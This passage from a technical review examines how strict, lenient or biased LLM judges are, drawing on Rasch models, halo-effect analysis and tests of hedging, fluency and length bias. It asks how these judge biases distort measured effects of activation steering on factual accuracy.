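In log-odds, the judge's severity appears in both arms and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In percentage points, the measured effect is nearly three times as large with the middle judge as with the lenient one. The relative improvement also depends on the judge. It is 53% with the severe judge and 5% with the lenient one. Two teams could therefore test the same steering vector on the same questions, make no mistakes, and publish very different effects because they chose different judges.

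Converting published pass rates into log-odds does not fully solve this. Severity cancels out for answers of equal quality, but a real arm contains answers of different quality. Suppose again that correct answers have a quality of 2 and incorrect ones −2, and that steering raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%. The pass rate rises from 50.0% to 57.6% with a judge of severity 0, and from 25.9% to 30.7% with a judge of severity 2. These are changes of 0.31 and 0.24 in log-odds. Researchers have to fit the model to the individual verdicts to remove severity properly.

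All of this assumes that each judge is equally severe in both arms.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much language models differ in severity when grading essays. The hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 1,000 points across five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored each essay. Twelve models from four developers each graded the Portuguese essays three times. Eleven of them graded the English essays, because one had become unavailable.

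On the Portuguese essays, leniency was measured relative to the human scores. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, scoring 30 points above the humans on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, scoring 189 points below them. The two models differ by 219 points, or 2.72 logits, which is more than the difference between the middle judge and the severe one in the table above.

The twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at .47 to .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, .53, although Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average. A constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would have had no reason to prefer either.

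Two trained raters also scored the English essays, and their averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the model judges' averages were spread over 15–33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but standard deviations, which allow for this, were still 8 to 15 times larger for the judges. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli treated a score of 4 out of 6 as a pass. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 86% of all essays passed with one trained rater but failed with the model. The figure was 4% when the other trained rater replaced the model.

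The Portuguese human scores came from essay-correction websites with no record of who gave them, so the zero point is uncertain. The spread among the judges doesn't depend on that zero point, and is still 219 points when measured from the judges' own average.

A single severity value per judge is also a simplification, because severity can vary with essay quality. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the humans. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A judge that is harsher on better answers would understate the benefit of a steering vector that improves them.

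An earlier study, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), compared ten models with human experts on two writing tasks and also found that some models showed weaker rater effects than others. Essay grading leaves more room for differing standards than checking a name or a date, so the 219-point spread is a poor guide to how much correctness judges differ. But the problem with correlation is arithmetic, so it applies to any kind of grading.

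### Judges that accept wrong answers

Some judges of correctness are very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. By those labels, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

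This was hard to see from overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted all the feedback would be right about 92.5% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would be right about 90.7% of the time, even though its J would be only 0.21.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. It was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid than a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, although its J was higher (0.37 versus 0.21). The difference in log-odds between accepting valid and invalid feedback was 1.8 for Gemini and 2.1 for the other judge. Gemini's J was higher because it was stricter, by between 1.2 and 1.5 logits, and extra strictness raises J when judges are this lenient.

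Judging feedback on code is harder than comparing two dates because the judge must work out what the student intended and whether the proposed fix would work. The result is most relevant to steering studies whose judges must assess claims without a reference answer.

### Judges that reject correct answers

Judges given a reference answer often err in the other direction. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o judged each response against the official answer from the National Fire Agency. To check these judgments, two of the researchers graded a set of responses themselves, using the official answers and the relevant legal texts.

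| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o judged its own responses and agreed with the humans on 88.3% of them. It passed 85% of the responses the humans passed (sensitivity) and failed 97% of those they failed (specificity). Overall, it passed 62.1% of responses while the humans passed 72.0%, so it understated the model's accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Any favouritism towards its own writing was too weak to offset its strictness.

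Many of the responses that the judge wrongly failed were more detailed than a concise official answer, and the judge treated the extra detail as a fault. The grading prompt probably contributed too, because it asked whether the response was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive", which is a stricter standard than correctness alone. If steering made a model's answers more detailed, a judge like this could report a loss of accuracy that had not happened. This is an inference, because none of these responses came from a steered model.

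Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found the same tendency on ordinary trivia. They tested judges on 998 answers from five question-answering systems, 400 of which people had labelled after looking up the facts. Three kinds of judge that were given only the dataset's reference answers had an average error of 16–20% on correct answers and 3–7% on wrong ones. These errors came largely from the references, which omitted acceptable answers or were out of date. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marked incorrect were in fact correct.

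The table shows the range of error patterns among these judges. The figures come from different tasks, so they do not rank the judges.

| Judge | Reference answer shown? | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 14 judges in Jain and colleagues | No | over 96% | under 25% | under 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Jain and colleagues | No | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o in Chae and colleagues | Yes | 85.0% | 96.8% | 0.82 |
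| Correct-or-incorrect judge in Feng and colleagues | Yes | 80.2% | 97.3% | 0.78 |

A judge can be lenient even when it has a reference. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-element checklists. Its totals correlated with the trusted ones at .921, but it credited answers with 0.46 elements too many on average. It made 0.47 errors per answer, so nearly all of them must have favoured the answer.

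In Sunkavalli's audit, the same version of Haiku was the most severe judge of the English essays, scoring them below the human raters by an average of 31% of the scoring range. A model's severity is therefore not fixed, so a team cannot simply look it up. Deshpande and colleagues also used Haiku 4.5 to grade hallucinations in steered text, but neither result shows whether it was strict or lenient there.

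### What a reference answer changes

Showing the judge trusted material mainly helps it tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on claims that a source document either supported or did not. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795, so J rose from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55. Using a more expensive judge made much less difference, even though the prices differed more than tenfold.

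A judge without trusted material relies on its own knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues call partial and unreliable. In their example, a model was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages it had been given did not settle the question. A judge given only this reply found no fault in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, which included a price range, it flagged the reply as wrong.

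Judges can still rely on their own beliefs when given a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference. When the false reference was a random name or term of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the false reference, which the judges often marked incorrect. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more explicit instructions did not fix it.

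GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% in the same test, so this is a smaller concern with stronger judges. It could still matter on TruthfulQA, where a judge that has learned the misconception behind a question might reject a correct answer even when it matches a correct reference. This too is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested false references.

One remedy is to give the judge independent evidence as well as the reference answer. Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the rest against a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The note is written in a separate step, without access to the answer. The grader's average error on correct answers was 8.2%, less than half that of the correct-or-incorrect judge in the table. Its error on wrong answers was higher, at 7.3% compared with 2.7%. Sensitivity rose by more than specificity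 fell, so the grader improved on that judge as well as being more lenient.

### What the prompt and the choice of model change

A very accurate judge can still be too strict or too lenient overall. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared 13 judges with humans on trivia questions that had reference answers. Some judges agreed with the humans on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model an overall score more than ten points from the humans' score. The best judges were within about five points.

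Judges have improved since then. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judge designs, made by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design was given the correct answers and graded the same 600 responses to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%.

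Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers marked correct. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt that included detailed instructions and examples. A judge with average accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 judgments. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be wrong answers marked correct and 4 would be correct answers marked wrong, which would inflate the judged model's measured accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. With the long prompt, the split would be about 11 and 10, so the errors would nearly cancel.

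Two points is small next to the largest steering effects on TruthfulQA, but some published differences between steering methods are no bigger. If a team changed its grading prompt between arms, that change could explain such a difference. If it used the same prompt for both arms, most of the judge's bias would cancel, provided the judge was equally strict or lenient in each.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the prompt. On 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, GPT-5.5's only errors were failing correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were passing incorrect ones. The answers came from another Gemini model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been more lenient towards its own family. The study could not test this because it had no answers from other developers' models, but the possibility is a reason not to grade a steered model with a closely related one. Reasoning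 effort made almost no difference to accuracy or leniency.

This measure of leniency depends on how many answers are wrong, because a judge can only make false passes on wrong answers, so it is not the same as severity in the Rasch model. A steering vector that makes more answers correct would reduce measured leniency even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

Rewording a prompt can also change which judges are strictest. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese essay rubric, the ranking of judges by severity stayed nearly the same (rank correlation, Kendall's tau = .89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed it more (tau = .56). An estimate of a judge's severity therefore applies only to that judge with the prompt that was tested.

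### Errors that every judge shares

The Rasch model detects differences between judges, but not leniency or errors that all of them share. If every judge became one logit more lenient, the estimated qualities would rise by one logit or the zero point would move, and the judges' relative severities would not change. If every judge accepted the same popular misconception, the model would estimate answers that repeat it to be high quality. No fit statistic would flag these answers, because the judges would be behaving as the model predicts.

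Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show that a panel of language models can be consistent and still disagree with people. They fitted the statistical model separately to scores from 17 language models and from eight people for the same 1,600 news summaries. The language models distinguished better summaries from worse ones with a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the people, but the two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. With only the larger models and the three human experts, the rank correlation was 0.69, so some of the disagreement was due to the five crowdworkers, who Narayanan also noticed applied a different standard. Checks within the language-model panel could not have revealed the remaining disagreement.

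Adding judges does not help if they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the 14 lenient judges used by Jain and colleagues had a specificity of 19.2%. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold.

The 96.5% accuracy in the comparison of 60 designs has a related weakness, because most of the reference labels came from the designs being tested. Whenever at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated it as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 labels, and they resolved the other 47 by hand. An error shared by 54 or more designs would therefore be scored as correct for all of them. Such errors are probably rare when the judge can see the correct answer, but the study provides no way to measure how rare.

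A researcher can use trusted labels from outside the panel to expose such errors and anchor the Rasch scale, but the people who supply those labels also differ in severity. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, compared five model judges with native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four judges were more lenient than the native speakers, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 was stricter by 1.1 points. The models being graded did better on the Egyptian questions, but the Egyptian and Iraqi graders differed in leniency and only one person graded each answer, so the researchers did not attribute the gap to the models' knowledge alone. A steering team would have the same problem if one person labelled its unsteered answers and another labelled the steered ones.

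## Do fluent and confident answers get undeserved credit for being correct?

Two judges can be equally strict overall even if one grades only the facts and the other marks down correct answers for being repetitive or hedged. Steering can change an answer's facts and its prose at the same time, so a researcher has to know whether the prose affects the judge's correctness scores.

### Deserved and undeserved correlation

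If a judge's scores for fluency and correctness correlate at 0.6, the correlation may reflect a real link between the two qualities, because a writer who knows a subject often explains it clearly. Psychometricians call such a link true halo, and they call the extra correlation that comes from the rater's own bias illusory halo. The raw correlation mixes the two, so it is not by itself evidence of bias.

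Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three ways illusory halo arises. A rater may form a general impression and apply it to every criterion, let one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominate, or fail to understand how the criteria differ. They also discuss two ways to detect it. One compares the correlations between a rater's scores on different criteria with those of experts, who may have some halo themselves. The other assigns each criterion to a different rater, so that no one scores both fluency and correctness, though all the raters may still react to the same feature of the text.

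### Correlating the residuals

A statistical measure of halo starts from the many-facet Rasch model and looks at what the model fails to predict.

1. Fit the model to all the judges' scores.
2. Take each score's residual (the actual score minus the expected one) and divide it by the standard deviation that the model predicts.
3. Take one judge and two criteria, and correlate the judge's standardized residuals on one criterion with those on the other, across all answers.
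4. Repeat this for every pair of criteria and average the results. Five criteria make ten pairs.

In this invented example, one judge has scored four answers for fluency and correctness.

| Answer | Fluency residual | Correctness residual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Both columns average zero. The products of the paired residuals add up to 3.0, and the squares in each column add up to 3.5, so the correlation is 3.0/3.5 = 0.86. When this judge scores an answer's fluency higher than the model predicts, it usually does the same for correctness.

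This correlation can come from the judge's own overall impression of an answer, but not from quality that the whole panel sees, because the expected scores already account for that quality. It can also come from a real feature of the answers that is missing from the model. For example, if grammar and vocabulary are more closely related to each other than either is to argument, their residuals will correlate even for a perfect rater. Like the severity estimates, the measure can miss a bias that every judge shares.

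### A model with two kinds of rater

Jin and Chiu proposed a different approach in 2022, which Eckes and Jin applied to real exam scores. It assumes that some raters use each criterion's own standard and others use one general standard for everything. In the notation of the many-facet model,

$$\ln \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = q_n - (1 - x_j)(d_i + t_{ik}) - x_j(d^* + t_k^*) - s_j$$

where $x_j$ is 0 for a normal rater and 1 for a halo rater. A normal rater applies the difficulty $d_i$ and thresholds $t_{ik}$ of the criterion at hand. A halo rater replaces them with a general difficulty $d^*$ and thresholds $t_k^*$, which are the same for every criterion. The analysis estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo group.

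For example, suppose raters give only a pass or a fail. Fluency has a difficulty of −1 and correctness has a difficulty of 1. A normal rater of severity 0 would pass an answer of quality 0 on fluency 73% of the time and on correctness 27% of the time. A halo rater would pass it 50% of the time on both. If the two criteria were equally difficult, the two kinds of rater would behave identically, so the model couldn't distinguish them.

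Eckes and Jin looked for halo effects in scores from a German exam for foreign students. Of the 18 raters who scored on three criteria, one had a halo estimate of 0.74, but with a standard error of 0.44. Of the 12 who scored on nine criteria, three had estimates of 0.95 or more, with much smaller standard errors. Yet the halo model fitted neither set of scores better than the ordinary model did, and using it changed examinees' ranks by only about one place on average. The analysis had little power to detect halo effects, because most raters scored only 20 to 50 essays and many of the criteria were about equally difficult.

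The model's definition of halo is also narrow. If a judge gave fluent answers extra credit for correctness but still scored correctness as the harder criterion, the model would not flag it.

### The essay audit's halo result

In the audit of essay judges described earlier, Sunkavalli planned to test whether language models show more halo than trained people. In the first comparison, they appeared to show at least as much. The twelve judges' residual correlations on the Portuguese essays averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49. The human benchmark came from two sets of English essays, with correlations of .00 to .07 on one and .26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of .148 by .116, just above the margin of .10 set in advance.

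Halo was also distinct from severity. Nova 2 Lite had the most halo, but its scores were only 23 points below the humans' scores, while Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, had a residual correlation of only .20.

However, the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and fitted one statistical model per set to the judges' and raters' scores together.

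| English essay set | Language models, range | Language models, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, no language model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. Sunkavalli concluded there was no credible evidence of excess halo in the judges, and treated this check as replacing the first comparison.

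The check doesn't establish that the judges have less halo than people. The same human raters had residual correlations of .00 to .26 when the statistical model included only human scores, and .36 to .59 when it also included the judges' scores. This is probably because there are eleven language models and only two people, so the estimate of each essay's quality mostly reflects the language models' scores. If the two people share a view of an essay that differs from that estimate, the difference appears in their residuals on every criterion and looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the check only after seeing the first result.

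### Scoring one criterion at a time

Sunkavalli also tested a remedy, which was to score each of the five criteria in a separate call so that the judge's other scores were not in its context. When six inexpensive judges scored 125 Portuguese essays again this way, the median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory, but the effect is large and the remedy is easy to apply.

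Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models on nine sets of human-labelled text, once with the whole rubric in a single call and once with a separate call for each criterion. They measured accuracy but not halo. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed the two methods to be within five percentage points of each other, seven were inconclusive, and four showed a clear difference, two in favour of each method. The single call raised accuracy on essays by English learners, by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on replies from AI assistants.

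The human labels may themselves show a halo effect, where a labeller's overall impression of a reply influences their judgement of its correctness. In the set of assistant replies, correctness labels correlated with overall helpfulness labels at 0.94. Helpful replies are often correct, but a correlation that high means few replies were labelled high on one and low on the other. A judge with the same bias as the human labellers would look accurate against their labels, so trusted correctness labels should come from checking the facts.

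For steering studies, these results favour having the judge score correctness in a separate call from fluency. This prevents one score from influencing the other, but the judge still reads the prose, so fluency could still affect the correctness score.

### The equivalent test for one verdict

A judge that gives only a verdict of correct or incorrect has no second criterion whose residuals could be correlated. The question then becomes whether its verdict changes with fluency, confidence or length among answers of the same true correctness. In a regression, this is

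$$\ln \frac{P(\text{pass})}{1 - P(\text{pass})} = a + b\,c_n + g\,f_n$$

where $c_n$ is 1 for a truly correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $f_n$ measures fluency. The coefficient $b$ describes how well the judge separates right from wrong. If $g$ is above zero, the judge favours fluent answers even when correctness is held fixed. Adding the product of $c_n$ and $f_n$ allows the effect to differ between correct and incorrect answers.

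This regression can still mislead when it is run on ordinary answers. Fluent wrong answers may also be closer to the truth than less fluent ones, for example by giving a date that is only one year off, and a judge could pass them for that reason. The fluency score should come from a separate call, because a judge that thinks an answer is correct may score its prose more highly.

### A two-by-two experiment

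Rewriting the same answers avoids the first problem. A researcher could take answers that a reliable source has labeled correct or incorrect, then make a fluent and a damaged version of each. The damage should resemble the effects of steering, such as repeated phrases or broken grammar, without changing the factual claim.

A person who has not seen the judge's verdicts should then check every rewrite. If a reader can no longer find the claim in a damaged version, counting that version as a correct answer in bad prose would make a reasonable judge look biased. The rewriting model may also make a claim sound more or less certain, a problem studied in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). That study had a judge compare the certainty of two texts in both orders, and the same check would be useful here.

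The table shows some possible results, using invented pass rates.

| Pattern | Correct, fluent | Correct, damaged | Incorrect, fluent | Incorrect, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose has no effect | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Fluency hides errors | 90% | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Damage hides correct facts | 90% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge is stricter on all damaged text | 90% | 75% | 40% | 18% |
| Judge loses track of damaged text | 90% | 65% | 20% | 40% |

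A judge may pass wrong answers because they read well, or fail correct answers because they read badly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and steering makes every answer less fluent without changing any facts. A judge with the third pattern would pass 55% of the fluent answers and 40% of the damaged ones, so steering would seem to lower accuracy by 15 percentage points.

In the fourth pattern, the judge becomes 1.1 logits stricter on both kinds of answer but separates them just as well in log-odds. In the last pattern, Youden's J falls from 0.70 to 0.25, and correcting for severity alone could not repair the judge's verdicts.

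Each answer is judged in both a fluent and a damaged version, so the effect of prose can be measured from the answers whose verdicts differ. Suppose that out of 200 correct answers, 24 pass only in the fluent version and 6 pass only in the damaged one. The pass rate is then 9 percentage points higher for the fluent versions. If prose had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 700 experiments.

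Apparently nobody has tested this on steered factual answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change how confident an answer sounds or the reasoning given with it.

### What happens when only the confidence changes

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes close to the ideal design for testing how hedging affects judges. It starts with 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions, half from GPT-4 and half from New Bing, with human labels for correctness. GPT-4o added phrases of confidence, such as "very confidently", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and people checked the edited answers. Each judge then graded the plain, confident and hedged versions using a reference answer.

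These are the pass rates of two judges on GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Version | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confident | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Confident | 94.4% | 26.3% |
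| Llama 3 70B | Hedged | 91.8% | 23.8% |

When answers were hedged, the smaller judge rejected almost half of the correct answers it had passed before. It also rejected far more of the wrong answers, so most of the change was a general increase in strictness. The smaller judge became 3.0 logits stricter on correct answers and 2.0 logits stricter on incorrect ones, while the larger judge became stricter by about 0.5 and 0.4 logits.

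Confident phrases lowered the pass rates of both correct and incorrect answers with both judges, with one exception. The largest drop was about 15 percentage points, for the smaller judge on incorrect answers. The exception was on New Bing's answers, where the larger judge passed 28.1% of the confident wrong answers and 26.8% of the plain wrong ones, a difference of two answers. The judges are therefore biased mainly against hedged answers, which still gives a confident wrong answer an advantage over a hedged correct one.

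All five judges in the study reacted to these phrases, including GPT-4o, although the effect shrank as the models became more capable. Human graders based their verdicts on correctness. The judges are from 2024, so current ones may do better, but a study of a steering vector that makes a model more cautious would still need to test its judge for this effect. Otherwise the vector could appear to reduce accuracy when it only added "I'm not sure" to correct answers.

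Evidence from job interviews suggests that larger models aren't always less prone to favoring confident answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored confident answers higher than hedged ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points on average. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model tested. However, these scores measure the quality of an interview answer, where confidence may legitimately count. The paired answers also differ in content. In an example about algorithms, the confident version adds that the method helps engineers evaluate performance, so its score may reflect the extra point as well as the tone.

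### Fluent reasoning can sell a wrong answer

Fluency has a clearer effect when the judge has no reference answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges a question and an answer, with or without the answering model's reasoning. In one test, 23.2% of the 500 answers were correct. The published error rates are shares of all answers, so the table converts them into separate pass rates for correct and incorrect answers.

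| Judge | Reasoning shown? | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 94% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 94% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 8% | 0.48 |

The reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept most wrong answers. In one case, the answering model named the wrong person in a music video and supported the mistake with a coherent story about a fan.

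Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more answers. Because most answers were wrong, its agreement with the trusted labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But it also rejected far more correct answers, so its J fell. Well-written reasoning affected strong judges too. Every judge accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1.

Reasoning contains evidence as well as style, so Tu and colleagues also tried to change fluency alone. They inserted true but irrelevant facts into coherent reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. The effect was stronger when the inserted statements were false. This supports the idea that judges give an answer less credit when its text is disrupted, although irrelevant facts disrupt a passage's logic more than its grammar.

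Such cues may be useful to a judge that lacks the knowledge to check an answer, because a model that goes off topic is perhaps more likely to be wrong. But when an intervention changes the prose without changing the facts, the cues no longer predict correctness, and relying on them becomes a problem. The study used ordinary model output, so applying this to steering is an inference.

### Length helps or hurts depending on the rules

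*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that reward length regardless of quality, such as by scoring a long, vague troubleshooting guide above a single command that fixes the fault. When judges assess factual correctness, length can help or hurt an answer. The fire-safety judge discussed earlier wrongly failed many responses because they contained more detail than the official answer.

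The grading prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) accepts an answer if any part of it matches the correct one, so a long answer that eventually gives the right fact isn't wrongly marked incorrect. However, a longer answer also has more chances to include the right fact among several guesses. The prompt fails answers that directly contradict the correct one, but a list of possible dates might not count as a contradiction.

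Two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same rules as the judge, which agreed with one of them on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%. This is evidence that the judge interpreted the rules correctly, but it can't show whether the rules themselves give fluent and confident answers undeserved credit, because the researchers followed the same rules.

To test directly whether length affects the judge, researchers can add true but irrelevant sentences to answers of known correctness. If the pass rate changes, the judge is responding to length or distraction. Adding relevant claims could also change whether the answers are correct, because each new claim could be false.

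### Evidence from steered text

Steering researchers have met related problems with judges of behaviour rather than factual correctness. *AXBENCH* describes an attempt to grade everything with a single prompt, in which the judge ignored a missing concept if the text followed the instruction. Success on one criterion hid failure on another, as in the halo effect, although a judge may also do this because it misinterprets a complicated prompt.

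In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and asked it whether it would adopt the style of a particular book. At a steering strength of 2, the model agreed in fluent prose, and GPT-4o-mini gave it +5 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to +5. At a strength of 10, the model agreed and then repeatedly wrote "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge still gave this answer +3 for corrigibility, but 0 out of 2 for fluency in a separate call.

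This example alone isn't enough to show whether the judge was wrong. The looping response scored lower than the fluent one, and it may have deserved some of its score because it began by agreeing. A factual answer that gives the right date and then loops would be hard to grade for the same reason. The grading rules need to specify whether the right date is enough, because otherwise two careful judges could reasonably disagree.

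Hundia and colleagues also warn that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination, which is one reason they filter out settings that produce too much broken text. Their hallucination scale runs from entirely accurate to completely made up, with no separate score for text that makes no claim, so broken text can raise the score of a vector meant to cause hallucination. A judge of correctness might fail the same text, making a vector meant to improve accuracy look worse.

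## How does steering change the answers that a judge must grade?

Hundia and colleagues tested a corrigibility vector that produced fluent agreement at a strength of 2 and an endless loop at a strength of 10. A judge that grades the fluent text well may misgrade the loop. The arms of a steering experiment can therefore differ in how hard their answers are to grade, as well as in how many are correct.

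### From a changed word to a loop

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a simplified language model to work out how strength affects the choice of the next token. In their model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha m(z)}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the unsteered probability of token $z$ and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The number $m(z)$ is how much more likely the token is, on a log scale, after examples of the target behaviour than after the other examples.

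Suppose a vector pushes a model towards caution, and the model has just written "The capital of Australia". In this invented example, $m$ is 0 for "is", 1 for "may" and 2 for "possibly".

| Steering strength | "is" | "may" | "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

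At a steering strength of 1, most answers are unchanged and a few have a different word. At 2, more than half are hedged. At 5, the model nearly always writes "possibly", and if the same token is by far the most likely after every word, the answer repeats that token over and over.

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "may" rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens in their theoretical model follow this pattern, and that tokens unrelated to the target behaviour peak at a lower strength than related ones. Between those peaks there can be a useful range in which the behaviour is common and the text is still varied. At higher strengths, the probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest $m$. The model unrealistically treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, but they found the predicted patterns in eleven real language models.

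The peaks also depend on the preceding text, so the same steering strength can leave some answers almost unchanged and badly degrade others. A single arm may therefore contain several kinds of text.

### Hedging, lost relevance and incoherence

Real answers don't always deteriorate in this order. Whether a model hedges depends on the examples used to build the vector, and it may drift off the question instead. On TruthfulQA, both appear as a loss of informativeness, like the one Skifstad and colleagues found with ActAdd.

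Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how accuracy changes as text becomes less coherent. They used Auto Steer, a tool that finds internal features matching a plain-language description and changes their activations. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of each response from 1 to 5, but correctness depended only on the chosen option.

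| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Style requested in the prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Requesting the same styles in the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the steering rather than from the styles themselves. The size of the drop also varied by style. On the smaller model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards "educational" cut it to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

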